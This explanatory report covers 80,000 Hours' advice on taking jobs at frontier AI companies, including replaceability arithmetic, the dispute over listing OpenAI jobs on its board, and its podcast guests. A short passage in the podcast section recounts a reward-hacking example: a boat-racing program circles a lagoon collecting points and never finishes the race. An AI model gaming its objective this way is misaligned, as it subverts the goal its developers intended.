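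Todd still sees some value in having a few worried people at every leading company, even a reckless one. The first few safety measures often require few resources, so a handful of employees might get them adopted, and they might also raise the alarm in an emergency. But Todd says that most people can't keep working somewhere whose mission they reject, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety has quit. Companies also restrict their most sensitive information to trusted senior staff, so a would-be whistleblower would have to rise through the company for years without coming to share its outlook.

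### Setting standards

A careful AI company might lead its competitors to act more carefully. 80,000 Hours points to Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about a year. If they did so because of Anthropic's example, then even Anthropic employees who don't work on safety, such as accountants, have contributed a little to safety at its competitors.

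But companies can find it hard to keep to a published policy under pressure. Anthropic has revised its own policy in ways that critics say weaken it, for instance by narrowing the range of people it promised to stop from stealing its models. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that all these companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and that this will push them to behave more alike. A company can also set an example only while it is at the frontier, so a company that wants to set one always has a reason to keep racing.

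### Speeding up AI

The main argument against joining an AI company is that most employees help it build AI faster, which leaves less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful".

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why this might not settle the matter. One is the hardware overhang. If research slows while factories keep producing chips, developers will have far more computing power when research resumes, and AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. OpenAI has made a similar argument for developing and releasing AI quickly. 80,000 Hours noted that Altman's large ventures in computing hardware cast doubt on his sincerity, because more chips make the overhang worse. The argument also assumes that chip production doesn't depend much on progress in AI, but successful models attract the money that pays for chips.

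Another reason is that one person adds little to machine learning research as a whole. An expert in the 2023 survey calculated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the total. The expert thought the benefits to safety of having a well-trained and well-placed person were probably much larger.

That fraction is too small for someone joining a frontier company, because most conference authors do not work on the most powerful models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways. If there are 1,000 such people, one more adds 1/1,000 to their number, six times the expert's figure. Mowshowitz's advice was "Do not be one of those people", and he called 80,000 Hours' guidelines on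 the subject very wrong. He did not object to real safety work at a company that the applicant had checked.

The expert also said that this reasoning does not apply to big actors such as major companies and funders. An organization that advises thousands of people is closer to a big actor than to an individual. If 200 readers each decide that their own contribution is negligible and take jobs, the advice has added 200 researchers. 80,000 Hours says it is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends looking for career capital elsewhere, but it does not rule the argument out.

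### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Applicants often reason that a company will fill the post whether or not they take it. The effect of taking the job is then

net effect = (benefit − harm of your work) − chance the company fills the post anyway × (benefit − harm of the replacement's work)

Suppose a safety-minded engineer gets an offer to help train more powerful models. On an arbitrary scale, her work would do 3 points of good, because she would cooperate with the safety team and raise concerns, and 5 points of harm by speeding up AI. The next candidate would do the same harm but only 1 point of good. If the company has a 90% chance of filling the post without her, the result is

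(3 − 5) − 0.9 × (1 − 5) = −2 + 3.6 = +1.6

Her work does more harm than good, but she improves the world by keeping out someone worse. Now suppose that she is also the better engineer, so that she speeds things up by 6 points, and that the company is so short of people that the chance of filling the post without her is only 50%:

(3 − 6) − 0.5 × (1 − 5) = −3 + 2 = −1

With her harm at 6 points, the job is worth taking only if the chance is above 75%. Nobody outside the company is likely to know whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and the company may not know either.

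80,000 Hours gives replaceability little weight here. It argues that a job offer is a sign that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so another able applicant increases the amount of work that gets done. It also considers replaceability too hard to model to be an important factor. Finally, it argues that someone who believes a job is harmful has a strong common-sense moral reason not to do it, even if another person would.

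This is a striking position for an organization that began by using replaceability to defend earning to give. That argument required only a modest assumption about other bankers, whereas the argument for taking a harmful AI job requires guessing how much more careful one engineer would be than another. JackM, a commenter replying to Koehler, thought 80,000 Hours had overlooked the possibility that some engineers would be more careful. If safety-conscious engineers do build AI more safely, he argued, they should perhaps apply even for jobs that speed up its development, and should prefer a less reliable company, such as OpenAI, to Anthropic.

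The formula leaves out two important considerations: the runner-up will work somewhere else, possibly for a competitor, and the engineer could have done something else with those years. If the runner-up has read the same career advice and has the same skills and worries, the formula's two terms nearly cancel. With a 90% chance that such a person would otherwise have filled the post, only a tenth of the benefit or harm remains.

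### Pay and colleagues

All of this depends on people keeping their original goals after they join. 80,000 Hours warns that employees may come to take the risks less seriously without hearing a good argument for doing so, because people tend to adopt the views of those around them. It advises them to keep friends outside the company and stay financially able to quit. It also thinks the job suits people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, though most applicants probably believe this describes them.

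A commenter on Koehler's post suggested that, to test their motives, people who say they are joining an AI company for the sake of safety could donate the difference between its salary and what a lower-paid safety job would offer. Reluctance to do so might mean that they want the job partly for the money.

Shares are harder to deal with than salary, because their value may fall if an employee persuades the company to delay a model. In the replies to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that this risk had essentially no influence on the positions he took inside the company, and that his social surroundings and the status of the job biased him far more. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee's claim may be true, but it is little comfort, because people can refuse shares much more easily than they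 can avoid being influenced by their colleagues.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained why he was about to help Anthropic write the document describing how its AI, Claude, should behave. 80,000 Hours now links to the essay from its company review.

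Carlsmith's case is unusually difficult for both sides because he accepts most of the premises of people who refuse such jobs. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from trying to build it.

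He joined anyway, mainly because he thinks he is well placed to improve the instructions Anthropic gives its AI. He thinks that even an AI that follows its instructions could cause a catastrophe if the instructions are bad. He also wanted to see first-hand what he had been writing about from a distance. He believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, since it can share safety research, model good practices and support regulation. But he doesn't regard that as decisive, because a person can do good work inside an organization that does harm overall.

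Carlsmith responded to each of the usual worries about working at Anthropic. He can publish freely on AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he needs the company's approval only to write about his work there. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people. When a reader asked why he was taking shares, he admitted that the conflict of interest was real. He was accepting them for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own freedom and security, and might give them up later.

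Those who tell engineers to refuse every job at a frontier company think this reasoning underestimates the institution. In their view, most safety work at the companies helps excuse further scaling while leaving the hard problems unsolved, and anything else it produces will also be used to make AI more powerful. They also think that anyone good enough to be hired by such a company could do good research elsewhere or work on policy, which these critics consider the most urgent need. One reader told Carlsmith that his essay was a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he could have campaigned for an international treaty.

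Todd attributes much of this disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think alignment research is hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only option. Those who expect humanity to survive, and AI development to continue regardless, are keener on improving the odds from inside the companies. That may describe most people, but it doesn't fit Carlsmith, who is very worried, supports global restraint and took the job. He differs from his critics in believing that one employee's work can push in a different direction from the company's, though he concedes that a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing.

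Carlsmith's role is a fairly good candidate for an exception, because few people have thought about the subject for as long and only the company can decide what goes into the document. For the same reasons, it is a poor precedent for a new graduate with an offer from the product team. Another reader pointed out that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views on regulation, yet the company's lobbying doesn't appear to reflect them. If so, employees have had little influence on the company's politics, whatever they have achieved in research.

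In 2026 Todd himself still thought the question was complicated, but he put more emphasis on motives. He noted that it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job in the world is a highly paid one at a famous, fast-growing company. He wanted people who join to have a concrete plan they couldn't carry out elsewhere, and to judge companies by whether they kept their commitments when doing so put them at a disadvantage. He also suggested that they write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and give the list to friends willing to hold them to it.

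## The dispute over listing OpenAI jobs

Someone who finds an OpenAI vacancy on 80,000 Hours' job board can read a few lines about the company, click through and apply, without working through the long list of considerations that comes before any advice in its review of AI companies. Critics began complaining about this in 2023, and by August 2024 the organization had cut back its OpenAI listings and twice reworded its description of the company.

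### The first complaints

The first complaint was a private email to 80,000 Hours staff in May 2023, which Remmelt Ellen (2024) later published in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. The email was about OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that the job board listed under "AI safety". One was for an IT support engineer to look after OpenAI's Macs and local network, and another was for a product manager to prototype Anthropic products.

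Ellen argued that OpenAI had drawn Google and others into a race to build larger models, and that Anthropic was heading the same way. Ellen suspected that more than half of the board's users knew little about this history, and nothing on the listings warned them. In the email, Ellen also complained of "align-washing", in which a company points to its safety staff to avoid regulation or attract idealistic engineers.

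Staff removed one listing, a software engineering job on OpenAI's human data team, because it now looked more focused on capabilities than the version they had first seen. For the rest, they referred Ellen to their articles. Ellen suggested adding a line of caution to the listings themselves, since people would look at a job without reading anything else on the site. According to Ellen, staff then stopped replying, except to say they were considering more content on the trade-offs.

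When Ellen went public in February 2024, the job board still had jobs with titles like "prompt engineer" and "IT support". Benjamin Hilton, who had written the company review, replied that the core reason for listing such jobs was that working at one of these companies could be "the best career step for some of our readers", even in a job unrelated to safety. His reply was consistent with the review, which put a lot of weight on career capital, but it doesn't explain why an IT support job had appeared under AI safety.

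### The call to remove OpenAI

The resignations and exit agreements at OpenAI that spring made the listings much harder to defend. On 3 July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that 80,000 Hours and similar organizations should stop advertising any OpenAI job. OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, 20% of the computing power the company had when it made the promise, but by Raemon's account the team got far less. Helen Toner, a former board member, had said that Altman repeatedly gave the board false information about the company's safety processes. Because of the exit agreements, the silence of those who had left earlier was little reassurance.

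Raemon accepted that some people should perhaps work at OpenAI anyway, and did not mind 80,000 Hours keeping its long review online, but objected to sending people there through a job board. Raemon thought that useful safety work inside OpenAI took unusual skill at resisting social pressure, and that a job board could not select for that skill. Raemon was less sure about information security jobs but wanted those removed too, and said that little short of Altman's departure would prompt a real reassessment of the company.

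Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. Barnes had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, and said the board had tightened its rules about a month earlier. It now listed only OpenAI's jobs in information security and direct safety work, a small percentage of those the company advertised. Barnes argued that even a reckless company would want to keep its models from competitors, and that the world is better off if those models don't leak. Barnes still thought the safety jobs could be very valuable, even if the people in them had little power and lower priority than those building more capable models.

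Barnes called the removed jobs "more tangentially safety-related". Ellen objected that this understated the change. The record supports the objection, because five months earlier Hilton had defended listing jobs that had nothing to do with safety.

### Judging a job by its description

With those jobs gone, the argument turned to whether OpenAI's safety jobs were really about safety. Raemon pointed to an opening for an alignment science researcher. OpenAI was seeking people who could write clean code for training models, wanted to "push the frontiers" of what language models can do, and wanted powerful AI to stay under human control. Raemon thought it 60% likely that this was really a capabilities job, and asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI were using the word "alignment" for jobs that did not help.

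Barnes preferred to judge the team. OpenAI said the team was working on ways to make AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise it directly, and Barnes did not expect that description to be a straightforward lie. The job board already left out some OpenAI jobs that sounded like safety work but might not be. Barnes would also stop listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its stated goal to focus less on safety.

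Raemon replied that a company that had broken a written promise to its own safety team had not earned this much trust. A description can also be sincere but wrong, if a team mistakenly believes that improving today's models will teach it how to control far more capable ones.

The publication test is a good idea because outsiders can check it, but it is slow and wouldn't have revealed the problem that started the dispute. The superalignment team published relevant research but reportedly lacked computing power, and nobody could have learned that from its papers or a job advertisement.

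### What changed on the listings

80,000 Hours changed its note about OpenAI on 5 July, two days after the post, and again on 8 August.

| | Before 5 July 2024 | From 5 July | From 8 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of OpenAI | "leading" AI company | "leading" AI company | "frontier" AI company |
| The listed jobs | No comment | "We recommend specific positions" | "We post specific opportunities" |
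| Other OpenAI jobs | No comment | Not necessarily recommended | Not necessarily recommended |
| The linked company review | "considerations" | "considerations" | "concerns about doing harm" |
| Warning about the employer | News stories about its safety work | None | Concerns about its "HR practices" |

Barnes credited the discussion with some of these changes and kept the note short so that people would read it. The note was still mild, using "HR practices" to describe threats to take back shares that employees had already earned. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind welcomed the update but thought it linked to the wrong news article, one about clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. If he were warning a friend, he would start with the threat to their shares. Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, had looked for the July version and couldn't find it.

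### Whether a listing is an endorsement

80,000 Hours says in the board's published rules that "we endorse the role, not the organisation". A listing means the job may be among the best opportunities for some readers, either because the work helps with a pressing problem or because it builds career capital. It doesn't mean the employer's other jobs are promising, or even that its mission is good. 80,000 Hours argues that most powerful organizations do some harm, and that socially minded people can't simply ignore all of them. It also says it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good".

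Jeff Kaufman, a commenter who broadly supported this approach, saw no contradiction in it because he believed a harmful organization can have a very useful job for the right person. He thought the board should list any job that is plausibly one of the best opportunities for somebody, given some reasonable set of values and beliefs about the world.

The value of a job depends on the employer. A commenter named Rebecca pointed out that recommending a safety job to a stranger implies that the company is run well enough for a newcomer to do the work. If earlier researchers couldn't get the computing power they needed, the next one may not even build much career capital. This seems right, and 80,000 Hours isn't in a good position to check. When its staff know the organization and the type of job, they normally look at a vacancy for less than a minute, which is long enough to tell a security job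 from a sales job but not to find out whether a team has the support it needs.

The job board's presentation also suggests a stronger recommendation than its rules do. In August 2026 80,000 Hours still described the jobs at the top of the board as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". A newcomer could reasonably conclude that someone had looked into OpenAI and approved of it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long involved in effective altruism, thought readers would predictably make this mistake, partly because 80,000 Hours does endorse many other organizations it lists. He said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of users saw a listing as a kind of endorsement. Nobody in the discussion had such a survey, so both sides were guessing what readers believed.

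Yonatan Cale had complained earlier about a related misunderstanding, that people took every job on the 80,000 Hours board to be high-impact when some were there only to build skills. By September 2023 he considered the problem mostly resolved, because 80,000 Hours had changed the board. Barnes has said that the distinction was never hidden, since each skill-building job has a "Career development" tag. Yet in July 2024 Cale wrote that effective altruists, himself included, had regularly used the board as a direct path to impact despite the disclaimers. If people that familiar with 80,000 Hours misread the board, newcomers probably do too.

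80,000 Hours does sometimes consider the organization behind a job. After reading news about Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, Barnes removed all of its opportunities from the job board without announcing it, so users learned nothing from the decision.

### Removal, warnings or two boards

Cotton-Barratt proposed splitting the board. One part would list only jobs at organizations 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. The other would list any other jobs that might be useful, preferably under a different name and on a different website. Kaufman said that if many users turned out to be newcomers who paid little attention to disclaimers, he would support something similar, with the more complicated jobs hidden until a user chose to see them.

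Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, preferred a single board with much blunter warnings. He compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't give bad ratings. In his draft note, he likened working at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful, and recommended against any job there outside safety and computer security. Cotton-Barratt was willing to keep the tobacco comparison but wanted the note to be more courteous and to acknowledge how much thoughtful people disagree about AI development. He also worried that if 80,000 Hours told people to treat an employer as hostile, the employer might become hostile to applicants who had followed 80,000 Hours' advice.

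A commenter named Elizabeth doubted that warnings could help at all. She argued that OpenAI is the most famous AI company, so anyone qualified to do good safety research there already knows about it. The listing would mostly affect people who were unsure about applying, by lending the job some of 80,000 Hours' reputation. A disclaimer might even make the job look better, since readers would assume that only a very valuable job could justify listing such a dangerous employer. She made an exception for information security, because a skilled security engineer might never have thought of applying to OpenAI.

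Kaufman conceded that he wasn't convinced the safety listings changed anyone's plans for the better, though he didn't see much harm in them either. One could reply to Elizabeth that knowing about a company is different from knowing that a particular team is hiring this month, but someone with a serious plan for working at OpenAI would presumably check its careers page. 80,000 Hours has published a breakdown of its placements by employer, but counting the hires at OpenAI wouldn't show whether the listings made a difference, because those people might have applied anyway.

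JackM, who had made a similar argument about the company review, thought removing the listings would leave the jobs to people who cared less about safety. This argument conflicts with Elizabeth's. If suitable people will apply regardless, removing the listings does very little harm, but if the listings bring in people who would not otherwise have applied, 80,000 Hours has more responsibility for what happens to them. Raemon doubted that even most committed effective altruists could keep their judgment intact inside OpenAI.

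Removing the listings would also have put little pressure on OpenAI. Ben Millwood, another commenter, doubted that anyone there would worry about it, and Raemon agreed. The main benefit of removal would have been to stop giving readers a false impression, and clear enough warnings might have achieved much of that while keeping the security jobs listed.

### The board since 2025

80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs and did not split its job board. In 2025, when it made AGI its main focus, it reorganized the board around jobs that might help AGI go well. According to its review of that period, it began tagging the most important jobs and testing ways to sort them by relevance as well as date. It also rebuilt its directory of organizations, which had highlighted the top employers for each problem. Staff spent less time looking for jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and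 relied more on outside evaluators for those.

Sorting makes the board more of a recommendation, because staff ratings now help determine which jobs people see first. 80,000 Hours publishes the formula for one of its sorting options:

score = 1,000 × (staff rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

A job rated 9 starts with ten times the score of a job rated 0. It stays ahead of a 0-rated job that is on its first day through its own third day, and falls behind on the fourth. A second option replaces 1.8 with 1.1, which keeps the job rated 9 ahead through its eighth day. Users can also sort by date, show only highlighted jobs or hide those meant for career development. These filters do part of what a two-part board would do, but they separate jobs by expected value and purpose, whereas Cotton-Barratt wanted to separate employers by how much 80,000 Hours trusts them.

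In late 2026 the directory on the 80,000 Hours board showed 39 open jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. The general entries for the US and UK governments had 29 combined, and the nonprofit Redwood Research had five. Anthropic's total had changed little since July 2024, when Ellen counted 33. These figures partly reflect how fast each employer is hiring, and 80,000 Hours says the number of jobs in an area doesn't indicate its importance. But someone browsing for work in AI safety will see a lot of jobs at the companies building the most powerful models.

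The directory has no entry for Meta or xAI. For each of the three companies it includes, the job count is labeled as covering only "AI safety, policy & security roles". This is broader than the rule Barnes described for OpenAI in July 2024, which covered only security and direct safety work. Policy jobs are a harder case than security jobs because a company's policy staff may lobby against regulation, and Ellen's original complaint included jobs that looked like lobbying.

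Geoffrey Miller, a critic who had called for stigmatizing the whole industry, later accused the job board of still advertising jobs in capabilities and lobbying. Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, asked for examples and said the policy was not to list capabilities jobs at frontier companies. Barnes also ruled out listing a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less damage in it than someone else, because that was too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. Miller replied that if nobody can reliably align superintelligent AI, safety research at these companies only gives false comfort, and no choice of job titles would make the listings acceptable.

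In the directory, 80,000 Hours also describes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in identical terms, as frontier companies with their own alignment, policy and security staff. Raemon's argument had depended on OpenAI being worse than the other two, but nothing in the three entries suggests that it is.

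## The 80,000 Hours podcast and its guests

The 80,000 Hours job board gives a few lines about each employer, while a listener to the organization's podcast may spend three hours hearing from someone who works at one. Robert Wiblin has hosted most of the show since it began in 2017. By June 2026 it had 338 episodes with a median length of two hours and 20 minutes, according to the Play Podcasts directory page *80,000 Hours Podcast*.

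An interview that long can recruit people as well as inform them. A written career review describes a job in general terms, but a guest can explain how they got theirs, including any wrong turns. Listeners also learn the field's vocabulary, which makes later conversations about AI safety easier to follow. In a 2017 episode, Dario Amodei explained "reward hacking" with a boat-racing game. The program was supposed to finish the race quickly, but it earned points for hitting targets, so it circled a lagoon full of targets and never finished.

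A long interview also gives the guest standing. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin introduced Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in September 2025 as "the legend himself". A student who had never heard of Nanda would learn in the first minute or two that he was someone to admire.

### The audience

The podcast's audience roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, by the count that 80,000 Hours published in its review of 2023 to mid-2025.

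| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews released | 24 | 33 | 45 |
| Listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Subscribers | 32,369 | 60,738 | 99,416 |

The 2024 total equals about 43 people listening around the clock. It averages less than four hours per subscriber, or fewer than two typical episodes, so probably most subscribers hear very little of the show and a minority hear a great deal. Listening time per subscriber was about the same in 2020.

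By June 2025 people were listening to or watching the podcast at a rate of 560,000 hours a year. Most of the growth came from video, with YouTube accounting for 64% of the hours that month, up from 20% in 2024. *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a late-2025 announcement from the podcast team, reported about 127,000 subscribers and said that around 80% of episodes would focus on AI for the foreseeable future.

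### Early interviews with OpenAI staff

In *#3*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei at OpenAI's office, when the organization had about 55 staff and a safety team of two. Amodei advised listeners to do a PhD in machine learning, or to start one and leave after an internship at OpenAI or DeepMind. He suggested they test their fit for the work by building a model from a recent paper and seeing how quickly they could get it running. He thought a 17-year-old could do this at home with a $1,000 graphics card, and that people who found it painful wouldn't enjoy the research either.

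Amodei was suspicious of safety work that couldn't be checked by experiment, and wanted even people doing mathematical or philosophical work on AI safety to learn machine learning. He generally told people to choose large labs over universities, though he admitted he was a bit biased.

Wiblin's questions were friendly, but some of them were good. He asked whether the risks were overblown, how much of OpenAI's work dealt with them, and whether it would be better for AI to arrive sooner or later. Amodei replied to the last question that he didn't have much control over the speed of progress. Wiblin did not ask whether a listener who joined OpenAI would add to that speed, although Amodei had said earlier in the interview that his own work might accelerate progress slightly. At the end, Amodei invited applications to OpenAI and also recommended DeepMind's safety team. Wiblin added that 80,000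 Hours was coaching people to get jobs "at places like OpenAI", which it considered among the most useful jobs anyone could have.

The next year, Wiblin and Harris (2018) presented a much faster route in *#47*. Daniel Ziegler, who had left his Stanford PhD after two weeks, described his six weeks of preparation for OpenAI. He took a list of about 50 important papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), read one or two a day, and reproduced a few, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. Catherine Olsson, who had moved from a neuroscience PhD to OpenAI and then to Google Brain, told listeners to "just dive in" and wrote a step-by-step guide to accompany the episode. Wiblin mentioned a grant program that might cover living expenses for people who wanted to follow the guide.

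Both guests expected that others could do what they had done, and some probably could. But both had studied at MIT, Ziegler had already been admitted to one of the world's best PhD programs, and Olsson got into OpenAI by writing to its chief technology officer, whom she knew slightly from MIT. The episode did not include anyone who had spent six weeks on the same papers and been turned down.

When Ziegler said in that conversation that OpenAI's safety team had the best approach, Olsson asked what it was the best approach to. She argued that AI safety is not a single field, and that people should first decide what they expect to go wrong. Ziegler agreed, but said an engineer could "off-load" some of these opinions onto other people and join a team that already had a plan. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to be useful quickly, but new engineers who follow it will tend to share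 the assumptions of the team that hired them.

In its career advice, 80,000 Hours still lists the interview with Olsson and Ziegler as a resource on technical safety research, alongside episode #23 (2018), in which Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, discussed how to become an alignment researcher. Leike returned to the show in 2023 as OpenAI's head of alignment, and was among the senior safety staff who resigned from the company in spring 2024.

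### Advice and questioning since 2025

Nanda's interview filled two episodes, the second about working at an AI company. At 26 he ran a team at Google DeepMind and had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom by then worked at major AI companies. He told listeners to write in public, contact researchers they admired and say yes to projects that scared them a little. When Wiblin asked whether beginners could use language models to catch up with a field faster, Nanda said anyone not doing so was making a mistake.

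In the first episode, Nanda said that the most ambitious hopes for his own field, mechanistic interpretability, were probably dead. The field tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internal computations. Wiblin went through the main complaints about it with him before they discussed who should join and who was hiring.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave the most direct argument for joining an AI company. In a four-and-a-half-hour interview in October 2025, he listed 39 useful projects and argued that a company like Anthropic would be the best place for many people to work, though he thought outside groups could be equally effective. Wiblin asked him much harder questions than he had asked Amodei, including whether anyone could trust Anthropic, what would make it stop developing AGI, and whether its work would make any difference.

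He also asked whether Karnofsky's financial stake in Anthropic biased him, but not until three hours and 39 minutes into the recording. The original episode notes mentioned the stake only in the title of that chapter. When 80,000 Hours re-released the interview in November 2026, it explained in the description that Karnofsky's wife had co-founded the company and was its president, and that he therefore could not be seen as independent no matter where he worked. This was an improvement, because few people listen to the fourth hour of a podcast episode.

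Rohin Shah, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, made a similar case in June 2026. According to the summary Wiblin posted, Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest influence on what gets done to make AI systems safe. His team was short of people who could build obvious improvements into a complicated product, so it needed software engineers more than before. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring more than Google DeepMind was.

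The attorney Tyler Whitmer appeared on the podcast in November 2025 as a critic of OpenAI. He had opposed its plan to sideline its nonprofit board, a plan that two state attorneys general had blocked. Whitmer called the compromise "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". A safety committee could now stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. He wanted OpenAI to give the committee a staff and add independent directors who understood AI safety. A listener considering a job at OpenAI would have learned a lot about its governance but would have had to work out alone whether to take the job.

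Wiblin sometimes tests one guest's claims on another. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, posted by Bensinger, excerpts an example from Wiblin's interview with Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI. Wiblin summarizes the view of DeepMind researcher Pushmeet Kohli that safety problems come up throughout machine learning, so the line between safety research and other research is blurry. He then puts this view to Christiano. The claim matters to job seekers because, if Kohli is right, almost any machine learning job can count as safety work.

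### Who gets invited

Between 28 August 2025 and 2 June 2026, the podcast released 22 new interviews mainly about AI. The table sorts them by the guest's main employer, using the dated episode notes on Play Podcasts. It excludes reruns, article readings, host commentary, interviews with 80,000 Hours staff, and an interview with a former US national security adviser that came from another podcast.

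| Guest's employer | Episodes | Hours | Guests or organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 5 | 15 | Kyle Fish and Karnofsky (Anthropic); Nanda, twice, and Shah (Google DeepMind) |
| University | 4 | 10 | Yoshua Bengio, David Duvenaud, Andreas Mogensen, Helen Toner |
| Nonprofit or independent research group | 13 | 33 | Including METR, Apollo Research, Forethought and the Pew Research Center |
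| Government | 0 | 0 | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable, since Bengio also runs a nonprofit and Toner directs a think tank at Georgetown University. Reclassifying them would not affect the companies' share, which is a little under a quarter of the episodes and almost exactly a quarter of the hours. The share is similar in the show's compilation of highlights from 2025, where four of the 17 guests who discussed AI worked at companies, again only Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

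None of the 22 interviews was with an OpenAI employee, a big change from 2017 and 2018. All the company guests worked on safety or related questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer. They are natural guests for this show, but they aren't typical of their companies' employees. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that three or four people at OpenAI were doing technical safety work. Listeners who know a company only through such guests may overestimate how many of its employees work on these questions.

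Critics don't fit into a single category in the table, because they can work anywhere. Besides Whitmer, the clearest critic was Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default. Harms argued that companies' attempts to give AI good values could get everyone killed. None of the 22 guests came on mainly to argue that superintelligence is far off or that its danger is exaggerated. Dean Ball thought it was too soon to regulate AI, but he also thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years.

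Replying to the podcast team's announcement, one listener suggested inviting François Chollet, Richard Sutton or Yann LeCun, well-known researchers who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI. The listener argued that even a host who was 95% sure these guests were wrong would learn to make a better case by talking to them. Wiblin answered that he had independently started to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive. 80,000 Hours now includes skeptics in its description of the people it interviews.

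### Whether an interview is an endorsement

Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that readers would take a listing on the job board as approval of the employer. That worry applies at least as strongly to interviews. A company's safety lead gets several hours, and often a warm introduction, with an audience full of the people the company would most like to hire. Even if he never praises the company, listeners who find him thoughtful and likable may reasonably conclude that people like him work there and that the company can't be so bad.

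One argument for interviewing company staff is that listeners need to hear from the people doing the work. Shah knows what stops a safety feature from getting into a product, which an outside critic mostly has to guess. Someone deciding whether to apply would learn far more from his interview than from a directory entry, including things that might put them off. Leaving company staff out would also make it harder to question them in public.

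This is a good reason to invite them, but the host still has to decide what to ask. Employees can't discuss everything they know, and they have chosen to stay. The show also interviews people who have left, who can fill some of that gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI, talked about his refusal to sign its exit agreement, and Duvenaud had led a team at Anthropic. Companies aren't alone in recruiting through the podcast. The notes to Toner's episode advertised a research fellowship at her think tank, and Harms used his to look for collaborators.

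The hosts' own commentary is sometimes more explicit than any interview. In April 2026 Wiblin defended Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its ban on fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. He dismissed the charges that the company was hypocritical, naive or undemocratic as "mediocre arguments dressed up as hard truths". Yet in November he wanted Congress to question company staff under oath, and suggested asking what Anthropic's safety case was. Unlike a regular listener, someone who found a single episode by searching for Anthropic might hear only the defense.

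### Listening and career choice

The best evidence that the podcast affects careers comes from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey. *Changes to the 80k podcast* reports that 45% of respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. One in five of the survey's 329 respondents named 80,000 Hours among their top four influences. If the 45% refers to this group, the podcast mattered to about 30 of them. The same announcement reports that in the 2024 EA Survey, the podcast did about as well as the main EA conferences at increasing people's ability to do good.

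These figures come from people who were already involved, and the podcast team used them to argue for its own expansion. The show has also asked listeners for stories about how 80,000 Hours had helped them. At the start of the episode with Olsson and Ziegler, Wiblin told listeners that donors needed to know 80,000 Hours had changed people's careers, and that it wouldn't exist without those stories. Someone who got a job after listening had much more reason to reply than someone who tried Ziegler's six-week plan and failed.

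None of this evidence compares listeners with similar people who never heard the show. Anyone who chooses to listen to three hours on AI alignment is probably already interested, so the podcast may influence where people apply more than whether they enter the field. One commenter on the announcement couldn't imagine the show getting anybody interested in AI work, since people who weren't already interested would never listen. Another had recommended the show to dozens of people when it covered many subjects, but to nobody since it switched to AI.

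The podcast can also influence people who never listen to it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI, has listened to the 80,000 Hours podcast since college and credits it with introducing him to many of the topics he now covers. Someone who changed jobs because of Patel's coverage would probably name him in a career survey rather than 80,000 Hours.

The survey evidence is also getting old. It mostly describes people who found the show when it was an audio podcast about many problems, whereas by mid-2025 YouTube accounted for most of the time people spent on the show. 80,000 Hours has warned that YouTube viewers may be less engaged than its other listeners.

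## Reading lists and introductory courses

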